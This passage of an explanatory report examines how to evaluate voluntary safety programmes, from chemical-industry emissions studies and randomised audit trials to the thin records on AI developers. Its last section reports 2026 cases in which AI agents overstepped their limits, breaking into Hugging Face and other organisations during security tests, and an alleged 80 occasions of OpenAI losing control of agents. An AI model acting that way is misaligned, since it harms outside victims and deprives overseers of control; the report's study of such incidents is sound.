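| 2008 | −30,300 | +2% |
| 2009 | −35,700 | −10% |
| 2010 | −39,200 | −12% |

They read this as a hint that the benefit strengthened over time. An effect from 2008 onwards is plausible because members had until the end of 2007 to certify, but a severe recession began at the same time. Members were more likely than other firms to make basic chemicals, which go into other industries' products, so their output may have fallen further. The draft's tests also compare 2009 and 2010 with 2005, when the estimate in logarithms was positive, so a significant fall from 2005 does not show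 that emissions were significantly lower than they would have been without audits.

The jump in the percentage column in 2006 and 2007 may come from a change in reporting rules. The EPA's short-form rule of December 2006 let more plants report without giving quantities, until Congress reversed it in time for the reports on 2008. Non-members' plants were smaller, so they probably used the short form more. If the data recorded those plants' releases as zero, non-members would seem to have cut their emissions in those two years, and members would look worse. Non-members' average logarithm did fall in 2006 and 2007 and rise again in 2008. Nobody appears to have checked this explanation, but an evaluator could test it by dropping every plant that filed a short form.

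Vidovic and colleagues also tried to correct for self-selection. A standard correction hardly changed the results. They then used instruments for certification, and one version estimated a cut in releases of 7.1 million pounds per plant in 2005, about 44 times the average member plant's annual releases. The other instrumented versions found no significant effect, but most had very large standard errors, so they add little evidence that certification had no effect.

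### Accidents after 2005

Li and colleagues' 2018 matching study of accidents covers 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms between 1996 and 2010. They found that certification had no significant effect.

The raw counts from their 2014 draft, which covers 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, show how little there was to work with.

| | 1995–2004 | 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' accidents | 32 (3.2 a year) | 23 (3.8 a year) |
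| Non-members' accidents | 59 (5.9 a year) | 36 (6.0 a year) |

Members' accidents became slightly more frequent and non-members' hardly changed. In the article's 2017 supplement, Li and colleagues give an adjusted estimate for these 1,460 plants of 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, with a standard error of 0.28 and a 95 percent interval from 0.46 fewer to 0.64 more. Members' plants averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year over the whole period, so the results are consistent with certification preventing about half of their accidents or making them far more common.

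A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. Here that threshold is 0.78 accidents per 100 plants a year, so certification would have had to eliminate nearly every accident at members' plants for the study to have that chance of detecting an effect. By the same rule, the emissions study would usually have detected a cut of 23 percent or more at a typical plant.

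In the smaller published sample, the estimates for accident severity suggest a benefit. There were about four fewer injuries per 100 plants a year (0.041 per plant), with an interval from 11 fewer to three more. Accidents were so rare that a single explosion injuring dozens of people could produce a difference of that size.

The yearly estimates include one significant result, a fall in 2009, when members had no accidents. If the tests are independent, six yearly tests at the 5 percent level have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. Members also had no accidents in 2004, followed by six in 2005 and seven in 2006. An event-time model with 2004 as its reference year would therefore make the audits appear to increase accidents. With outcomes this rare, a longer baseline is much more reliable.

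Li and colleagues' explanation, that safety is in every firm's own interest, may be right, but the interval is so wide that the study provides little evidence of a result to explain.

### Who counts as certified

Both teams treated every member as certified from 2005, although a company could wait until the end of 2007. If a third of the plants became certified in each of those three years, an average of five sixths of the members were actually certified over 2005–10. A true cut of 12 percent would then produce an estimate of about 10 percent.

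Using each company's actual certification date would fix the dilution but bring back self-selection, because companies chose when to certify within the three years. Studies of ISO 14001 by Toffel and by Russo found that early adopters performed better than late ones, so the companies that certified in 2005 may have been the ones already improving.

Companies could also prepare in advance, since they knew about the rule from mid-2002. An evaluator can keep these early improvements out of the baseline by ending it in 2001 and excluding 2002 to 2004.

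Another reason to leave those years out is that the researchers did not know who belonged to the association then. Andrew King supplied the membership lists up to 2001, and the association's website showed who had certified from 2005. Li and colleagues say the association refused to provide membership records despite repeated calls and emails. Both teams therefore assumed that a firm listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been a member throughout.

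Firms that resigned are a bigger problem, because a company that did not want auditors on site could leave. Both teams limited their member group to firms that stayed. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues dropped the post-2001 data for firms that had left by 2005. Vidovic and colleagues counted a firm as a member after 2005 only if it had obtained its certificates, and excluded plants that moved between the member and comparison groups.

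An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose every plant releases 100 pounds in 2001. By 2010, a fifth of all plants have expanded and release 150 pounds, while the rest release 80. Certification has no effect on emissions, but every member that expands resigns to avoid an audit. The remaining members average 80 pounds and firms that never joined average 94, so the audits seem to have cut emissions by 14 pounds. If the evaluator instead keeps every 2001 member in the member group, including those that resigned, both groups average 94 pounds and the estimated effect is zero, as it should be.

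This second approach estimates the rule's effect on all firms that belonged before it, including any that left because of it. The public would probably care more about that than about the effect on firms that stayed. The researchers had the 2001 list, so they could have used this approach.

A certificate might also have changed how regulators treated members, who, according to Li and Khanna, already got fewer planned safety inspections. The estimates would combine any such change with the effect of the audits.

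### When firms join in different years

When there is a single starting date, a regression with a constant for each plant and a year effect gives the same estimate as the simple subtraction. For about two decades, economists used the same regression when firms joined in different years and assumed that it gave a sensible average of the effects. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, showed that the estimate can be badly wrong.

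The regression combines every comparison between two groups of firms, including comparisons of late joiners with firms that have already joined. In this invented example, every firm would release 100 pounds a year without the programme, and membership cuts releases by 5 pounds in the first year, 10 in the second, and so on.

| Pounds released | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
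| Firm A, joins in year 1 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Firm B, joins in year 3 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Firm C, never joins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

From the first two years to the last two, B's average falls by 7.5 pounds, while C's stays the same. Comparing B with C gives −7.5, which is B's true average effect. But A's average falls by 10 over the same period because its benefit is still growing. Comparing B with A therefore gives +2.5, as if joining had raised B's emissions, and the regression combines this estimate with the correct one.

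Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, offered a solution. They estimate a separate effect for each group of joiners in each year:

ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | joined in year g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | not yet joined by year t]

ATT is the average effect on the treated. Each calculation starts from the year before the group joined and compares the group only with firms that have not joined by year t, or that never join. The evaluator then averages the results using weights chosen in advance.

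This problem affects King and Lenox's fixed-effects estimates, because their model compares the firms that joined after 1990 with the 130 founding members as well as with firms that never joined. The bias is probably small, because each comparison group counts roughly in proportion to its size, and firms that never joined outnumbered the founders by about ten to one. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's plant fixed-effects estimates have the same problem, as do the models of 33/50 that pool firms joining in different years.

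The certification studies don't have this problem because they use one date for every member. A study that used each company's actual certification date would need the newer method.

### Trends that only look parallel

Evaluators usually support the parallel-trends assumption by showing that outcomes in the two groups moved in parallel before the treatment. Vidovic and colleagues relied on a graph in which the average emissions of members and non-members followed parallel paths until 2008. A more formal check is to estimate leads of the treatment and test whether they differ from zero.

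Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, showed that such tests often miss differences large enough to matter. If members' emissions were already falling 3 percent a year faster than non-members', the gap would grow over three years to about 0.09 in logarithms, or about one standard error in the emissions study. A test at the 5 percent level would detect it only about 17 percent of the time. Between 2004, the last year before the rule, and 2010, the same trend would have produced a gap of 0.18, larger in magnitude than the effect of −0.13 that the draft implies for 2010.

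Roth also found that reporting only the studies that pass the test can make the bias worse. A study with diverging trends passes when random error hides the divergence in the early years, and the same error then distorts the baseline for the later years.

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) suggests replacing the yes-or-no test with bounds. The evaluator finds the largest year-to-year divergence between the groups before the rule and assumes that later divergences were at most M times as large. Setting M to 0 assumes the trends were exactly parallel, while setting it to 1 allows the groups to have drifted apart as fast after the rule as they ever did before it.

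If the largest earlier divergence was 0.03, then with M equal to 1 the groups could have drifted apart by up to 0.18 by 2010, in either direction. The 2010 estimate of −0.13 becomes a range from −0.31 to +0.05, before allowing for sampling error. The conclusion that emissions fell holds only if M is below about 0.7. A reader who thinks the recession affected members and non-members very differently should choose a much larger M and conclude that the data cannot show whether emissions fell.

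The evaluations of Responsible Care by King and Lenox, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, Li and colleagues, and Vidovic and colleagues all predate these papers, and nobody seems to have repeated them with the newer methods. The American Chemistry Council still publishes before-and-after figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, and that nearly 1,200 of their plants undergo third-party audits. Non-members' plants also report their releases of these pollutants to the TRI, so an evaluator with a list of members and their membership dates could at least check whether non-members' releases fell by as much.

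## Randomised trials and independently measured outcomes

Difference-in-differences relies on parallel trends, which no test can confirm. An evaluator who uses a lottery to decide which firms get the programme doesn't need that assumption. The result of a lottery has nothing to do with a plant's age, its managers or its plans to clean up, so the two groups differ only by chance. On average,

E[Y(0) | chosen] = E[Y(0) | not chosen]

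and the bias from self-selection disappears, including the part due to old pipes and anything else that no database records.

### What a programme can randomise

Associations are unlikely to assign membership at random, because they cannot force firms to join and would probably not turn away half of the firms willing to pay their fees. An association could instead send out invitations at random and use the invitation as an instrument for membership, as the EPA could have done with its 33/50 program. But only 13 percent of the companies that the EPA invited to 33/50 accepted. At that rate, if joining cut a firm's releases by 20 percent, releases in the invited group as a whole would fall by about 2.5 percent. Detecting that would take roughly 60 times as many firms as a trial in which every chosen firm took part.

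Lotteries are more practical inside a programme, where an association or a regulator can randomise which firms it inspects, which auditor it sends, or which members have to follow a new rule first. Responsible Care's members had until the end of 2007 to get certified. If the association had drawn lots for who would certify in 2005, 2006 and 2007, the later groups would have been a fair comparison for the earlier ones until the last group certified. INPO has no non-members, so drawing lots among its own plants for a new kind of review may be the only way to get a fair comparison group.

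### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for 233 of 473 plants, most of them textile factories. The other 240 plants kept the old system as a control group.

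The researchers assigned each of the 233 treatment plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Control plants reported paying their auditors 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically within ten days. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

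Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some control plants. The table shows how many readings of particulate matter, an air pollutant, fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

| Readings just under the limit | Auditors | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Control plants | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with assigned auditors | 39% | 14% |

At control plants, the auditors reported 7 percent of these readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, control auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings, and the new system cut this by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers paid them, so better auditors do not explain the change.

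About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41). Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of it. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern fits the regulator's behaviour, since it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

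An evaluator with only the audit reports would have reached the opposite conclusion. The reports showed plants in the new system polluting 0.10 standard deviations more than control plants, because their auditors were hiding less of the pollution. The lottery made the two groups alike, but the treatment still changed what auditors reported. The same reporting bias could affect comparisons based on the TRI.

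The trial changed the assignment, the fee, the checks and the bonus together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had some effect of their own.

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hires its auditor. They give ISO 14001 certification, an option for Responsible Care's members, as an example. Lenient auditors could be one reason researchers found no clear effect of certification after 2005, but no evaluator seems to have repeated the auditors' checks to see how lenient the auditors were.

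### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected. After inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent, relative to the comparison firms. The lower injury rates lasted for at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed jobs, sales or firms' survival.

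Levine and his coauthors counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs that employers keep for the safety agency. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspectors often find gaps in these logs and make firms fill them in, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled after the federal agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

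The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study classified its design as non-experimental and rated the causal evidence as moderate, although Levine told Congress that the team had analysed the inspections the way scientists analyse a clinical trial. The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they could not identify the firms that were on it but not selected. They picked comparison firms by industry, region and size instead. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited.

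The Department's classification seems right, because a comparison firm may never have been on Cal/OSHA's list, perhaps for reasons connected with its safety. But the two groups had similar injury records and trends before the inspections, which makes the result more convincing than most matched comparisons. Agencies could let researchers avoid this problem at almost no cost by keeping their lists and recording which firms were randomly selected for inspection.

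Levine was speaking at a hearing on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise workplaces with good safety records. OSHA reported that participants' injury rates were far below their industry averages, but firms needed a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Levine imagined that 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and that the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms' injury rates have fallen by luck, and only those firms are admitted. They now look safer than their industry and seem to have improved since adopting the methods. Comparing their improvement with other firms' would not reveal the error, because the programme selected them for having improved.

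### Safety committees in Bangladesh

The trial closest to self-regulation tested enforcement by a group of companies. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed, the government of Bangladesh required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. Columbia Business School's *Improving Workplace Safety* describes how North American clothing companies and retailers, including Walmart and Target, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety to hold their suppliers to higher standards. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 multinational buyers that had committed to enforcing the committee rule. An earlier version, Boudreau (2020), reports a sample of 84 garment factories, 41 of which she randomly assigned to enforcement.

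The factories where the buyers enforced the rule complied with it significantly better. Measures of physical safety and of workers' awareness also improved, though Boudreau describes the gain in safety indicators as small. She found no negative effect on wages, employment or productivity. The gains were largest in well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction.

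The last result matters for voluntary programmes. If well-managed firms are more likely to join, a programme could help its members a good deal and still do nothing for firms that a government later forces to join.

In Gujarat and California a public agency backed the auditors and inspectors, whereas in Bangladesh the pressure came from competing companies acting together. The Bangladesh effort was only partly self-regulation, because the companies were buyers policing their suppliers rather than themselves, and the rule they enforced was a law.

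Boudreau measured safety with indicators rather than accidents, and with 84 factories she had little choice. Even at the highest accident rate estimated for American chemical plants, 4.31 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, 41 factories would have fewer than two during the trial, which lasted nearly a year. As Boudreau also notes, misreporting would bias the comparison only if the treatment changed how truthful people were. The treatment in Gujarat did change this, but there the researchers were trying to make auditors more truthful.

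### Deaths in accredited hospitals

Evaluators can also have good outcome data without random assignment. Hospitals in many countries can ask an outside body, such as the private Joint Commission in the United States, to accredit them against a set of standards. Deaths are a better outcome measure than a hospital's own account of its procedures, because counting them leaves little room for judgement.

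*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found benefits, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. The most commonly measured outcome was deaths in hospital, which is not fully independent because a hospital can lower the number by sending dying patients home sooner. Counting every death within 30 days of admission, wherever it happens, avoids this problem.

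*Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* used the 30-day measure for heart attacks. Patients at accredited hospitals were somewhat less likely to die, but they were no less likely to be readmitted and their stays were no shorter. The accredited hospitals also treated sicker patients, so an unadjusted comparison would have made accreditation look worse than it was.

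An evaluator with good records can adjust for how ill the patients were, but adjusting for the kind of hospital that applies for accreditation is harder. A hospital with more specialists and better managers may find accreditation easier to get, and would have fewer deaths even without it. Some studies in the review found fewer deaths in hospitals that complied closely with the standards than in hospitals that did not. Those comparisons have the same weakness, since good managers can improve both compliance and survival.

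Following hospitals over time removes the effect of their permanent differences, as it does for chemical plants. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) followed hospitals alongside a comparison group and found no significant improvement overall, while deaths in hospital rose. Accredited hospitals may have begun to receive sicker patients, but the researchers doubted that this fully explained the rise, because deaths from heart attacks also increased. If accreditation does change which patients a hospital receives, even a perfect count of deaths would give the wrong answer unless the evaluator could also measure how ill the patients were.

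### Air quality on unwatched days

Independent measurements can also mislead when the people being measured know when to expect them. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA uses monitors to decide whether each American county meets national limits on particles in the air. A county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories and may lose highway funding. The EPA estimated that a monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. Many sites therefore used the sixth-day schedule, and the EPA published the dates before the year began.

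Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared days when pollution monitors ran with the five days in between, using satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 for the areas around 1,193 sites. The satellite passed over every day and detected 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days. The gap was more than 7 percent when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit.

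A six-day cycle doesn't match the working week or the weather, so there is no obvious innocent explanation. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to cheat, and found no gap around sites that measured every day or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous air pollutants, most of which followed the six-day schedule but had no legal limit to enforce. When a one-in-six-day monitor closed, the gap around it disappeared.

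Local governments seem to have played a part. Cities were 10 percent more likely to issue bad-air warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in counties where many people worked in wood-products factories. These factories usually run well below capacity, so they can shift production from one day to another.

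Measuring more often helps. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3 percent and not statistically significant. Unannounced measurements should also help, as the repeat checks in Gujarat did. Zou doubts that a random schedule would be easy to keep secret, because local agencies run the monitors and need notice to collect the samples.

Monitors can be influenced in other ways. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studies Chinese cities whose monitoring stations are run by outside firms. The assignment of firms was unrelated to the cities' characteristics, much as in Gujarat, but a city could still sign other contracts with its firm. Air pollution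 dropped around the time of such contracts. The cities may have been buying influence, as the title suggests. If so, assigning monitors at random is not enough when the two sides can do other business together.

### Short trials and firms outside them

The Gujarat trial lasted two years and the Bangladesh trial less than one, which may be too short to detect slow effects. A short trial can also overstate the long-term effect. Duflo and colleagues warn, for example, that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

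The trials also covered few sites, in places where the authorities or the buyers had agreed to take part. An association that expects a bad result can refuse. Gujarat's regulator often punished the worst violations, and more honest audits probably would not have reduced pollution without that threat.

Random assignment also does not prevent spillover. Some of the Gujarat auditors worked at both treatment and control plants, and those whose readings had recently been checked became more accurate at the control plants too. Duflo and colleagues think these auditors had realised that someone might check them anywhere. The control group was therefore getting part of the treatment, and the trial probably understated the effect on honesty. In California, the chance of an inspection may have made every firm in a dangerous industry more careful, including the comparison firms. Levine acknowledged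 that the study could not measure this.

To measure such effects, an evaluator would have to randomise whole regions or industries, then compare unselected firms in the treated regions or industries with firms in the untreated ones. Each region would count as roughly one observation, however many plants it contained, so the Gujarat trial's two regions would provide only about two observations.

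## What is recorded about AI developers' safety

All of these methods need a measured outcome. Evaluators of chemical plants had the TRI, though it contained errors. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, file no comparable data. By December 2026, researchers, campaigners and governments were keeping several records on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of these records cover inputs and outputs, such as promises, published documents and tests. Only the lists of incidents come close to recording harm, and some of the most serious cases of 2026 became known late or because an outsider spoke up.

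### Promises and safety frameworks

In July 2023 the White House got seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting the results, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, using what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off,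 scored lowest, at 13.3 percent.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no published evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it kept its practices private. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but its details support the lower figure. The commitment has three indicators. Three companies met two of them, and two others scored lower but above zero, so they must have met one each. That makes the average 16.7 percent.

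A company can also earn a point without changing what it does. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no models that generate either. All 16 got the point for describing what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies selling models would do that anyway, so the commitment probably had no effect.

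Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other companies averaged 40.7 percent. Forum members are the nearest equivalent to Responsible Care's members, but this gap is no better evidence that membership has an effect than the raw gaps between chemical firms were. Some of the other companies hardly develop models, so the gap depends heavily on which companies Forum members are compared with.

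A score for kept promises also depends on what the companies promised. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to stop development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Because weaker promises are easier to keep, a company could score better while being less careful.

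The institute, a think tank that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published this edition in July 2026. Its staff collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted them into 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where A is 4.0 and F is 0. The table shows the overall grade and three of the domains.

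| | Overall (score) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B− | C− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | D | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D | C− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | D− |
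| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D− | F |

The safety framework column grades an input, a company's written plan for managing dangerous models. Information sharing is an output. For the "current harms" column, the experts judged evidence such as how models performed on safety benchmarks, and they also considered military contracts, but nobody counted people harmed, so the column doesn't directly measure outcomes. Companies can still rank differently on frameworks and current harms. Meta's framework grade was a full grade higher than those of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba, while its current harms grade was a full grade lower than theirs.

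Small differences in this table mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much they disagreed. Companies also affect how much the experts see. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and Mistral objected that the framework does not suit companies that let users download their models.

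### Disclosure and published tests

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only outputs, in this case what companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the researchers, who gathered the information on the other six themselves. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported these figures as current in October 2026, and noted that they measure what a company publishes rather than how good its model is.

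The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but these scores are not directly comparable. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which led companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies that disclose very little. Changes to the list of chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) similarly distort comparisons of its totals over time.

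New companies account for only part of the fall in scores. Six companies that the researchers had also scored the year before lost 15.5 points on average, with Meta down 29 and Mistral down 37. It is unclear how much of that drop came from harder questions, but some of it came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

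Most of what outsiders know about a particular model's safety comes from its system card, which the developer publishes at or near release. A system card may report how often the model refused to help with a weapon, or whether it tried to deceive the testers. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results, though the card sometimes includes tests by outside groups. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish many evaluations but too little about their methods for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a model might have scored well because it had seen the questions before.

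### Incident lists and legal duties

Of these records, only incident lists cover harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project whose editors review cases that volunteers submit, mostly from news stories. It covers everything from fake videos to crashes of self-driving cars, so frontier developers account for only some of the entries. Its counts for past years can also change. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the field, counted 123 incidents for 2023 in its 2024 edition. The 2025 edition reported 233 for 2024, a rise of 56.4 percent, which implies 149 for 2023. Editors had presumably added about 26 older cases in the meantime. Comparing the two published counts directly would give a rise of 89 percent.

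Legally required reports could reveal some incidents that journalists don't hear about. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million a year. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

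The threshold is high. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the duty covers only incidents with deaths or injuries, or in which a catastrophic risk has materialised. For catastrophic risks, the law thinks in terms of 50 or more deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage. (The text of the law adds models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.)

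In July, during a security test, OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on a computer without step-by-step instructions) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, did not apply. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In November, a panel convened by the governor recommended wider reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026), but that is still a proposal.

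*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and lists getting the government enough information on serious incidents among the work still to be done. The law does not yet provide a public count of incidents. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary, but it will be anonymised and aggregated. An evaluator could use it to see whether the industry's total had risen, but not to compare members with non-members, because it will not show which company had each incident. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

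The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include a death or serious harm to even one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. But the reports go to officials, and the EU does not seem to have published any numbers.

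### How the 2026 cases came to light

Three cases from 2026 give a rough test of how well incidents get recorded.

| | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told whom, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI learned of it in August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |
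| Google | May | Not public | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In the Medicare case, which involved Australia's public health insurance system, the developer found out and told the government, but ten to 14 weeks after the event. Google's case took three to five months to become public and might have taken longer without the press report. None of the three became public through a legally required report.

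An evaluator who counted the serious incidents of the first half of 2026 on 1 July would have missed the Medicare case, Google's, and at least some of Anthropic's. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during security tests going back to April. Recent months will therefore look safer than they were, and a recently launched programme will look better than it should. One remedy is to wait a fixed time, such as a year, before counting any month's incidents.

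The expert grades also miss incidents that outsiders don't know about. Google's case had already happened when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but no outsider could have told the graders about it. The institute's summary ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, citing its broad tests and its work with outside testers. The attack does not make that grade wrong, because the grade covered how thoroughly OpenAI tests compared with its rivals, not whether it runs each test well.

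Discovery also depends on the victim. Hugging Face, a technology company, has the staff to notice an intrusion and the confidence to announce it. A small business or a town council might never notice one, or might blame ordinary criminals. A list of discovered incidents will therefore overrepresent attacks on well-defended victims, and a developer whose agents happened to enter poorly monitored systems would have fewer incidents on record.

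### Reports, detection and agent-hours

After July 2026 there was more reason to look for safety incidents. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, and journalists and state officials were asking questions. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of its agents during testing, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that OpenAI's effort to understand it has been extensive and transparent.

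No court has ruled on these allegations. Even if the figure of 80 is right, it would not show that OpenAI is far more dangerous than a rival that has confirmed one incident, because the rival may have looked less carefully, defined loss of control more narrowly, or never received a subpoena. The fact that the lists are longer also does not show that 2026 was worse than 2025.

The number of incidents on record is

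N = H × λ × d

where H is the number of hours that agents ran, λ is the number of incidents per hour, and d is the share of incidents that somebody detects and reports. A safety programme is supposed to lower λ. In this invented example, it does.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 1 million | 4 million |
| Actual incidents | 50 | 100 |
| Share detected and reported | 20% | 60% |
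| Reported incidents | 10 | 60 |
| Reported incidents per million agent-hours | 10 | 15 |
| Actual incidents per million agent-hours | 50 | 25 |

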